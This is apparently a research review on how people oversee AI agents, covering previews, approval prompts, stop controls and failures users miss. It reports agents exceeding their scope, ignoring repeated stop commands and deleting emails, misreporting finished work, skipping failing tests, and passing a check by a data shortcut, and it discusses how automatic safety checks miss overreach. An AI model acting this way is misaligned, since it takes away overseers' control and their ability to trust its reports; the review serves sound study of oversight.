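| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 3% |

In every group, at least 73% of people trusted each flawed plan. Although 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, taking part in the planning did not significantly improve people's judgment, and on the alarm task it made their judgment worse. Their edits slightly improved the currency plan but lowered the average quality of four of the other five plans, including all three that had been correct.

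He and colleagues think the plans misled people by looking plausible. The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

The participants also could not see how a step would turn into an action. This agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so when the currency plan put both exchanges into one step, the agent carried out only one of them. A tutorial had explained this rule, but participants had to remember it while reading a plan that sounded right. Those who reworded a step could not tell whether they had improved it, because they did not see what action the new wording would produce.

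Some of the misplaced trust is more reasonable than it looks. The plan for the credit card debt counted as flawed, but it led to the correct outcome in 78% of fully automatic runs. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but during execution the agent tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Participants could not have learned this from the plan, because it left the choice of itinerary open. When they could check each action, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. Agents can also depart from a plan the user has approved.

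The study is better evidence about faults in carrying out a clear request than about silent assumptions. Participants compared plans with a task somebody else had written, for a bonus of five pence per good plan. The bookkeeper knows what "old" was supposed to mean, so might notice a wrong definition sooner than a stranger would notice two exchanges in one step.

### From the plan to its effects

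He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step of the plan, so that users can see what their edits would do. This helps only if users can understand the action, which for many agents is a piece of code.

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system that addressed this problem for spreadsheet users. A language model turned a typed request into code, which the system then ran. A separate program translated the code back into numbered steps in plain English, which the user could edit and submit as a new request. The researchers called the method grounded abstraction matching because the steps show users how detailed a request has to be, using an example based on code the system has produced.

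In the paper's example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks for the average length of their missions, without specifying how to count the missions. Some results are blank. The paraphrase shows that the system divided each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", the label for space shuttle flights, appears in their list of missions. For anyone who never flew on the shuttle, it divided by zero. The journalist edits that step to count the commas in the list and add one.

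The paraphrase is more trustworthy than a summary written by the agent because it comes from the code, but the translation was imperfect. When Liu and colleagues submitted paraphrases as new requests, the results matched the originals about 85% of the time. The system showed the paraphrase beside the result, after the code had run. That did little harm because the system could not overwrite the user's data, but an agent that deletes files would have to show the paraphrase before running the code.

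In a study with 24 people, half saw paraphrases. The other half used a version that prompted them to break down their request and specify the form of the answer. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. But the paraphrases helped people find the system's wrong choices. One task asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the system sometimes counted the ones the city had hosted. One participant saw "Host City" in the paraphrase and immediately redirected the system to the "Winner" column. People with paraphrases also more often recognised a partly correct answer and built on it to do the next part of the task, 19 times compared with 7 in the other group.

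A dry run shows which cases the rule stated in a paraphrase would catch. He and colleagues propose that an agent first plan and carry out a task in simulation, so that the user can inspect the results and decide where to get involved. They did not test the idea. For the bookkeeper, a dry run would be a list of the files the agent is about to delete, which is easy to produce. A dry run is much harder to produce when later steps depend on the outside world. For example, an agent cannot find out how a supplier will answer an email without sending it.

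### An email sent unseen

The obvious way to preview an email is to show the user the finished draft. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people react when an agent sends an email without showing them the draft. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. They all did the same five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5 and described what seemed most confusing or risky.

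| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email than for any other task. In their comments, all 20 objected that it had sent the email without checking with them, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent took an action they had not authorised.

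Authorisation is less clear-cut here than the definition suggests, because the task was to have the agent write and send the email. A user can ask an agent to send an email without approving wording they haven't read. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email, but still thought a person should review it first, because they might have wanted to add or remove something.

High stakes alone did not make the students want approval. Submitting the wrong version of an assignment could cost a student marks, yet students wanted approval least for that task. The agent only identified the right file and left the submission to the student. Pochampally and colleagues think the email provoked a stronger reaction because nobody could take it back and another person would see it, though they acknowledge that the two tasks differ in other ways. The email also had the lowest success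 rating, so weaker work may explain part of the drop in trust. In a milder case, eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved the schedule as a file.

The study cannot show that a preview would prevent delegation regret, because no participant used an agent that had one. The email task always came second, so task order may have affected the results. The participants were a small group of computer science students, so the study doesn't establish how common the reaction is among other people, though people using real accounts might well object more strongly.

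Afterwards, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. The researchers propose showing outgoing messages in a draft window and displaying the changes made to edited files. They also warn that previews slow the agent down and that showing every step may not be feasible. The students had just had an unpleasant surprise, so their requests are weak evidence of how carefully they would read previews after they had seen many of them.

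### Why approval prompts become a habit

Magentic-UI is designed to limit approval prompts to actions that need them. It always requires approval for actions its developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never for harmless ones such as scrolling. For actions that could be either, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is required. Even so, six of the twelve participants in the Magentic-UI study saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Refusing an action stops it but does not tell the agent what to do instead, and four participants wanted a third option besides yes and no.

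Coding agents can produce many more approval prompts, because a single job may involve hundreds of commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It says users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

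A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern safe actions, a user who reads each one carefully will also approve 97%. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Figures from Cursor, another coding tool, support this. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's automatic checker blocks only about 4% of the actions it reviews, and it reviews only actions that simpler safeguards have not already handled.

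Users get into the habit of approving prompts because most are safe. As a hypothetical example, if one prompt in 200 is dangerous and each takes 15 seconds to read properly, a user would spend 50 minutes reading for every dangerous command. Someone who approves without reading saves nearly all of that time and usually suffers no harm, which makes them more likely to do it again.

An experiment reported by Anthropic is better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

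The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands each method stopped, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post reports both kinds of error for a previous version, which blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

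Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. Anthropic did not assign people to either method, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, built the check and used the findings to justify making it the default. The same post promotes longer uninterrupted runs and says business customers using the check complete about 25% more code changes. But the company does not claim the check is better than careful review. Its earlier post calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who examine every action, and both posts recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

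Automatic checking can stop a harmful action, but it does not reveal what the user meant. The earlier post describes someone who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent set out to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The check would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. But the check has to interpret the same vague request as the agent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered.

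Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. This shows that users don't approve every plan by reflex, but not that they catch most bad ones, since some rejections may only be requests for refinement. The finding seems to conflict with the misplaced trust that He and colleagues found, but people using Claude Code are usually judging plans for their own work. They are also well placed to judge whether a plan is what they want, whereas a permission request often requires them to judge whether a command is safe, which many users cannot do.

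### What a preview of the invoices must contain

Whether a preview exposes the three silent assumptions that the bookkeeper's agent made depends on its wording.

| What the bookkeeper sees | Meaning of "old" | Deletion | Shared drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: "Find the old invoices, clear them out, report back" | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Approval prompt: "Allow the agent to delete files?" | Hidden | Shown | Hidden |
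| Paraphrase: "Delete all invoices dated before the current tax year" | Shown | Shown | Hidden |
| Dry run: names and folders of the 340 files affected | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |

The plan fails because it repeats the bookkeeper's words, and the bookkeeper will read the intended meaning into them. A useful preview has to replace each vague word with the rule, action or location the agent will use. It should take these from the command the agent is about to run, as Liu and colleagues did with code, because a separate summary could leave out the same choices that the plan left out.

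The list of files contains every invoice the agent is about to delete by mistake, but few people would find them among 340 names. The preview should pick out the files that would be deleted under one meaning of "old" but kept under another. Here those are the unpaid invoices from earlier years, which the agent's rule deletes and the bookkeeper's rule keeps. An agent that has missed the ambiguity has no reason to look for them. But a program could show a few standard facts about any batch of files, such as where they are, who owns them and whether the invoices are paid, without detecting the ambiguity.

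The preview might read, with invented numbers: "Permanently delete 340 invoices dated before 1 January 2026. 215 are in your folder and 125 are on the shared drive. 28 are unpaid." It should appear once, before the first deletion, because the bookkeeper would stop reading if there were 340 separate prompts. The bookkeeper should also be able to type "by old I meant paid, and archive them", since a refusal alone would leave the agent to guess what was wrong.

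None of these studies tested a preview like this one, and people's misplaced trust in flawed plans suggests that some would approve it anyway. But the bookkeeper has a reason to pause at "28 are unpaid", because the firm still has to collect that money.

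## Stepping in while the agent is working

Suppose the bookkeeper never saw a preview, and notices after 40 deletions that unpaid invoices are disappearing. The other 300 files are still there, but a correction works only if four things happen. The bookkeeper has to notice the mistake in time, and the message has to reach the agent before it finishes. The agent has to revise its goal, so that "old" now means paid. It also has to deal with the steps it has already taken, by restoring the unpaid invoices if it can and discarding the list of files it drew up under the wrong rule.

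### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, noticed in time that her OpenClaw agent was deviating from her instructions, but she could not stop it from her phone. She had connected it to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. Her request, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, ended "don't action until I tell you to". The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

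While working on Yue's real inbox, the agent said it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Landymore quotes the exchange from Yue's screenshots in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post that Ahmed (2026) quotes in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The agent was running on the Mac mini, and she ended its processes there. The agent later said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

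Yue's instruction was explicit, so the case is evidence of a failed stop control rather than of a vague request. The agent also lost the limit she had set. Yue thinks this happened because her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the condensed conversation left out her instruction. In compaction, the program condenses the earlier conversation when it becomes too long for the model to process at once. She was not sure this was the whole cause. She had deleted every setting she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but wondered whether she had missed one. The agent later told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but this is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just mentioned the instruction.

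A stop control should have worked regardless of what the agent had forgotten. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" to its stop commands. These phrases closely match two of Yue's three messages, so the program apparently had not recognised those messages as commands and had passed them to the agent as ordinary conversation. The release notes do not mention Yue. Even in the new version, a stop phrase counts only if it is the entire message, so "Stop, those are unpaid" would probably still go to the agent as conversation.

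All of these accounts are based on Yue's own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is also based on one news report of what she wrote.

### When a message reaches a working agent

A message sent during a run usually has to wait until the program next calls the model. The model requests one or more actions, and the program carries them out before calling it again with the results. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* gives the current rules for messages that arrive in between. By default, the program lets a running action finish. If the model requested several actions to be run one after another, the program then skips those that have not started and shows the model the message. If the model requested that they run at the same time, they all run.

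How many files a correction can save therefore depends on how the agent has divided up the job, which the user may not know. Suppose the bookkeeper types "wait, I meant paid" just after the deletions begin, with 215 of the 340 files in the bookkeeper's own folder and 125 on the shared drive. If the agent deletes all 340 with one command, or sends separate commands for the folder and the drive together, the message comes too late to save any of them. If it deletes the files in the folder first and those on the drive second, the message saves the 125 on the drive.

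OpenClaw's users can also choose what a new message does to the run.

| Setting | Work in progress | When the agent gets the message |
|---|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | The current action finishes, and the program may skip later ones | Before the model's next response |
| Follow-up | The whole run finishes | In a new turn afterwards |
| Interrupt | The program aborts the run | At the start of a new run |

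Similarly, in the coding service Replit's *Message Queue*, a message waits for the current turn to finish unless the user presses "Steer now". A separate Stop button interrupts the work.

Steering and stopping are easy to confuse in a chat window because both can begin with "stop". According to OpenClaw, a stop command reports what actually happened, but a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the run has stopped. A message may also appear in the chat without the agent having received it. A "Send now" button can interrupt some running actions, but if the agent is only waiting for a background command, the button ends the wait and the command keeps running.

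Developers are shortening the wait before a user can correct an agent. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), users on some connections have been able to correct OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it finishes its response since September 2026. But a correction in words only works if the model reads it and responds well, while a stop command should work even if the model does neither. Someone who sees files disappearing should therefore use the stop control first and explain what "old" meant afterwards.

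### Whether the agent changes course

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents act on a message that arrives while they are working. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, a shop and the shop's management pages. A language model rewrote each task so that the opening request was faulty and a later message corrected it. The later message can be an addition, which supplies a missing detail, a revision, which corrects a wrong one, or a retraction, which drops a requirement the user does not want after all.

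The agent first carried out the faulty request to the end, which showed how many actions it took. The program then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. Zou and colleagues judged the result by whether it matched what the user finally wanted. They tested six models, all since superseded. The table below, calculated from their counts, gives success rates for the strongest and the weakest.

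| Later message | Claude Opus 4.5 without it | Claude Opus 4.5 with it | Mistral Large 3 without it | Mistral Large 3 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

Agents made most of these gains within about ten actions of the message. Opus still failed almost half the tasks. No agent received the complete, correct request at the start, so the benchmark can't show how much of this failure was due to the change of plan and how much to the difficulty of the tasks.

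One example shows how an agent can accept a correction and fail to apply it. The user asks whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University takes longer, and by how much. The agent opens the map, fills in a starting point in downtown Pittsburgh and requests directions. The user then says the trip starts at Randyland, another place in the city. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changes the starting point and has the site recalculate the route. The bookkeeper's agent could fail in the same way by agreeing that "old" means paid and then working through the rest of its original list.

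Adapting took few extra actions. With additions, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, though the models wrote between 38 and 1,699 more tokens. After a revision, Opus took 12.0 actions on average, compared with 16.3 when it never received the message and kept pursuing the mistaken request. This comparison makes corrections look efficient because the alternative is to continue the wrong task. It does not measure what the user would have saved by giving the right request first.

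The timing of the message affected models differently. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Over the same range, Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 30% to 24%. Zou and colleagues infer that stronger models can repair work in progress while weaker ones get stuck on their earlier assumptions. The evidence for the weaker models is shaky, because the paper gives Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek identical rates on all five sites at three of the four timings, which looks like a copying error. Opus's result doesn't mean users should wait, because Zou and colleagues designed the messages not to invalidate earlier progress, whereas the bookkeeper's agent may mishandle more invoices the longer the bookkeeper waits.

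The team also tried up to three interruptions in a row, starting from requests with a mix of missing, wrong and unnecessary details. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no interruption to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Mistral's rose from 3% to 12% with one, but only to 13% with two and 14% with three. A third interruption did not raise DeepSeek's success rate.

Each message also supplied information the task needed, so these increases do not show that agents cope well with repeated interruption. After the third message, Opus had everything it needed but succeeded less often than when a single message corrected the request (52–55%). The requests were different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that correcting an agent piece by piece makes it less likely to succeed. The bookkeeper would probably do better to send "by old I meant paid, archive them, and only in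 my folder" as one message than to send three.

The simulated user in InterruptBench always interrupts at the set moment and names the right detail, so the benchmark does not measure how often real users interrupt or whether they notice that something is wrong.

### A spreadsheet agent that waits

An agent can give its user more chances to notice a mistake if it pauses between steps. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, an Excel add-in that works in steps and lets the user inspect or change each one before the next begins. This matters more in spreadsheets than in most documents because a cell displays a number and hides the formula that produced it.

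The team first had eight people use a simpler version to work out what a food warehouse should reorder. This version described each step, highlighted the cells that had changed and let the user correct that step alone. All eight found such corrections useful, but five hesitated to make them because they could not predict the effect on later steps. Four complained that the highlighting showed which values had changed but not how the agent had calculated them. Participants also found many small steps disruptive and large steps hard to check.

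Sabouri and colleagues made Pista pause only when the agent changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It displays the formula behind a change, so a user can check one formula instead of the 500 cells it fills. If a user's edit to a step affects later ones, Pista redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original version, so the user can safely try a change and go back. Before starting, it also lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values.

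Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then did one financial task with Pista and another with a version that lacked these features. That version made all its changes at once and summarised them afterwards.

| Average | Pista | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems noticed per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per message to the agent | 12.9 | 27.6 |
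| Relevant points when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. People using Pista could write shorter messages because they were correcting one step rather than restating the whole task. They could also better explain what the agent had done, which should help anyone who has to find which of the agent's choices led to a bad result.

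The evidence that Pista helped people notice errors is weaker. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the number of problems noticed, and their count includes problems the system flagged. They conclude that taking part in each step exposes errors that a later review would miss, but they base this on participants' comments. One participant said the explanations revealed a formatting choice they would not have thought to check. Five said the list of decisions exposed discrepancies, but that list appears before the run, much like a plan preview. No participant received Pista's formulas and explanations after an uninterrupted run, so the study can't separate the benefit of pausing from the benefit of a better explanation.

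Twelve of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the spreadsheet they made with Pista. Participants also trusted Pista more, and one "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work. Checking less because of that trust is worrying, since people completed only about half of each task with either version. Reviewing each step may make users feel responsible for a result without making it more accurate.

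Pista's pauses also take up the time that delegation was supposed to save. In a hypothetical job with 20 steps that each take a minute to review, the user spends 20 minutes on work the agent might have finished alone in five. Sabouri and colleagues measured effort by the number and length of messages, which leaves out the time people spent reading. Even in a one-hour session, only ten of the 16 participants used the explanations and six used the display of formulas. A session that short can't show whether people would still read carefully at the fiftieth pause. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers refused the dangerous command much less often after 50 prompts than at the start.

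Pauses are therefore most worthwhile before steps that are hard to reverse or that many later steps depend on.

### Knowing what to watch for

Pausing an agent does little good if the user does not know what a mistake would look like. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes this problem in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there test whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary analyses in a way that other scientists would accept.

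Passi and Singh divide oversight into auditing, which happens after a run, monitoring, which happens during it, and steering, which to them means setting limits and giving guidance beforehand. (OpenClaw uses "steering" for messages sent during a run.)

In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used the data from a single fly for the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A user watching the run for error messages or strange numbers would have had no reason to step in.

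Some mistakes leave a sign that an expert can spot quickly. In another test, the agent labels when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looks at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, Ryo can tell that something has gone wrong without reading the agent's log.

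Ryo also described an error that this check would miss. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, even though the program runs without errors and the graph looks right.

Passi and Singh recommend that designers choose a few such signs for users to watch, because the full record is too long. They cite a study in which a system of five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A user following the run would have to read them while the agents were still adding more. For the bookkeeper, a good sign might be the number of unpaid invoices removed so far, which should stay at zero.

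Giving an agent more guidance beforehand reduces the need to watch it, but has drawbacks. The laboratory's scientists debated whether to give agents only the goal and the data or to spell out the method as well. In one small experiment, an agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt than with the short one, but used more tokens.

Passi and Singh argue that putting a human in the loop is not enough to make an agent safe. A person can intervene effectively only if they understand what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing and have real control over it. In the products Passi and Singh studied, developers tended to concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. A supervisor who can pause the agent but has little understanding or view of its work cannot prevent many failures, and may still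 be blamed for them.

Yue understood the risks better than most users and could read on her phone what the agent was about to do, but she could not control it with her messages, so a better display would not have helped her. The biologists had a different problem, since a better stop button would not have helped them notice the substituted fly.

Passi and Singh want organisations that use agents to share the burden of supervision by giving supervisors time, training and clear authority to halt a run. They support this with close observation of a few experts, but did not test whether their recommendations reduce failures. The laboratory's scientists also examined most runs after the agent had finished, so the fieldwork is better evidence about what people need to see than about how well they keep up with a live agent. Passi and Singh expect more reliable agents to be harder to supervise in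 one respect, because people relax when a system is usually right.

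## Why users fail to notice what the agent did

Even experienced users often don't watch an agent work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely followed an agent live, and they skimmed its log when they opened it. They mostly gave agents small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards. Users like these have their main chance to notice a mistake after the agent has finished, and whether they notice it depends on what they can still see of the work.

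Four things can hide a mistake from the user, either during the run or after it.

| What hides the mistake | In the invoices example |
|---|---|
| The agent acts too quickly, or too often, to follow | 340 deletions scroll past in a few seconds |
| The log lists steps by time and not by goal | The rule for "old" appears once, among hundreds of routine steps |
| The effects fall outside the place the user is looking | The bookkeeper checks the folder while the shared drive loses 125 files |
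| The agent's own account is wrong | The agent reports that it archived files it in fact deleted |

These problems need different remedies. Slowing the agent down would let the bookkeeper see each deletion, but it would not correct a false report. The bookkeeper would learn nothing about the shared drive from an accurate report about the folder.

### Too quick to follow

A computer-use agent operates websites and programs by clicking, scrolling and typing on their ordinary screens. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 employees of a technology company to design how such an agent should interact with customers on a coffee chain's website, and then to run it there on a real account. Although the participants watched attentively, seven lost track of whether the agent was running, stuck, stopped or waiting for them, and seven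 could not accurately recall what it had done. One found four items in the cart at checkout instead of one. Another had chosen a design that did not mark the agent's actions on the page, and did not see it add four croissants.

The agent acted on the web page and explained itself in a chat panel beside it, so participants had to follow both at once. Seven paused the agent to catch up, and one ignored the chat and watched only the page.

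Changing the amount of detail displayed did not solve the problem of users failing to notice what the agent did. One participant displayed everything the agent could report about its actions and got "way too much text". Another displayed only the name of each action and asked for items with oat milk. The agent opened the menu pages one by one, and the participant could not tell whether it was working correctly.

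These people had 30 minutes to design an agent with an unfamiliar tool. Customers ordering coffee would have less to keep track of, but also less reason to watch as closely.

### Ordered by time, not by goal

The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* were closer to ordinary users. All 31 were new to agents, though most of them used chatbots often. They tried two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, on tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides for a talk. The study found five barriers to using the agents.

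| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour did not match what users expected | Operator asked a participant to take over and sign in to a slide program, and the participant thought it was handing the job back |
| The agent presumed trust | It chose a hotel room without asking what kind the participant wanted |
| The agent did not adapt to how people like to work | It made a deck of bat photographs with almost no text, for someone who knew little about bats |
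| Communicating with the agent took too much effort | Participants could not pick out the important steps in long logs |
| The agent judged its own progress poorly | Operator stayed stuck on slide-making websites that it could not control |

The agent made the bat slides on the unstated assumption that the speaker was an expert, which was easy to spot in the result. The logs are a bigger obstacle to noticing what the agent did. Some participants wanted regular updates and others wanted only the finished product, but both groups found the logs hard to read because every entry had the same format, so milestones didn't stand out.

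Participants still liked the agents, which received average scores of 70 to 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, depending on the agent and the task. Novelty may explain some of this, but people can apparently be satisfied with an agent while misunderstanding much of what it does.

Both studies tested agents from 2025. A newer agent would probably put the right number of croissants in the cart, but that would not make its actions any easier to follow.

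Mittal and colleagues argue that a chronological log leaves the user to work out which steps served which part of the request. The bookkeeper's log might contain 700 entries, such as "open file", "read date" and "delete file", with the rule for "old" in the third entry. The bookkeeper would have to suspect the rule already to pick it out. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also missed small but consequential errors when they checked an agent's work in a wordy list of steps.

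This kind of log also has no entry for a step the agent skipped. One participant in the study by Liang and colleagues compared the agent's messages with a diagram of the steps it was supposed to take and found that a planning step was missing. Mittal and colleagues recommend displays that group an agent's actions under the user's goals, which would make such a gap easier to see. They point out that business process researchers already compare records of how a job ran with a model of how it should have run, a method called conformance checking.

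### Changes in the wrong place

People naturally check the place where they asked for the work, but an agent can change other places too. To find out what goes wrong when people delegate, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, published between January 2025 and June 2026. They read a sample by hand to draw up categories of failure, used a language model to look for categories they had missed, and then had the model sort all the posts, which turned up 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. They counted only failures in the agent's behavior, such as exceeding the task, and left out cases where it wasn't capable enough.

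Their taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Largest categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), wasting time or money (9.1%) |
| Keeping to instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), execution deviation (11.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Execution misrepresentation (10.3%) |
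| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Unsanctioned scope expansion (7.5%), not asking before a serious action (4.2%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | A single category, such as skipping a failing test to make the tests pass |

Unsanctioned scope expansion means working outside the task, as the bookkeeper's agent did on the shared drive. In one scenario the team based on the Reddit reports, a user tells a coding agent to work only in a payments service's folder. The agent edits a settings file in a different project. The user happens to see this in the command log and reminds the agent of the limit, but it does it again a few minutes later. If the user had checked only the payments folder, they would have seen nothing wrong.

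Execution deviation occurs when an agent departs from the expected procedure, including a plan the user has accepted. This matters because several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One looked at the plan and did not care what happened in between. A Reddit user described the risk: "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

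The percentages are shares of the failures people wrote about, not the rates at which agents fail. People can't report failures they didn't notice, so the posts presumably under-represent hidden ones. The communities also mostly discuss coding. When two of the researchers checked 95 posts by hand, the language model's labels were nearly always right, but it had found only about two thirds of the failures. The mix of failures also changed over the 18 months. Failures to keep to instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the monthly total, while problems with stopping and resources grew. The team tentatively suggests that agents now follow instructions better, so people give them bigger jobs.

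### Accounts that are wrong

In execution misrepresentation, the agent misreports what it did. One Reddit user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it reported that it had. In another scenario from Mittal and colleagues, an agent reports that it has created a document and removed a repeated paragraph from three others, but the new document is empty and the other three are unchanged. When the user objects, the agent insists that the edits went through. The user redoes the work and then has to check every other success message from the session.

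The reasoning that an agent displays can also be wrong. In the study by Liang and colleagues, a participant asked for a large latte. The agent added a medium one to the cart but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large one. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons around 10% of the time, and so confident that "you don't get to know". The 10% figure is one person's impression, but when an agent always sounds confident, users lose a clue that people rely on in conversation.

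Users can also misread an accurate record. One participant designing a coffee agent opened its technical display, which included the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and other elements on a web page. The participant mistook this for the agent's reasoning and misdescribed what the agent had done.

Sometimes the agent gives no report at all. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 14 of the 31 participants ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking automated visitors. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many participants did not realise anything had failed. Some blamed the security settings on their own computers. They had as little to go on as Don in Brennan's example, who had only a prompt.

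The bookkeeper's agent, by contrast, misled its user with a truthful report. Another developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked an agent's work against the reasoning the agent gave. That check would catch the medium latte but not the misreading of "old", because every deletion followed the agent's rule exactly.

### Severe failures seem harder to notice

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers. They first asked participants to describe a failure from memory. Only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read scenarios for five categories, said whether each had happened to them, and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. With these prompts, participants between them recognised all 23 categories. For example, 13 of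 the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

Participants tended to rate the more severe categories of agent behavior as harder to notice. The rank correlation between average severity and average ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. They rated bypassing a security control, acting without asking and misreporting what the agent had done as both severe and hard to notice.

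This finding rests on ratings of written scenarios. Participants didn't have to find failures in an agent's work, so the survey measured only which failures they expected to miss. The direction of the link is also unclear. Participants may have judged some failures severe partly because they seemed hard to notice, since damage can build up before anyone finds it. Each category's average came from only 14 to 17 people.

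People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. But people can report having experienced a failure only if they noticed it, so this difference doesn't necessarily show that experience makes failures easier to spot. Someone who didn't notice their agent bypassing a security control would sincerely answer that it had never happened to them.

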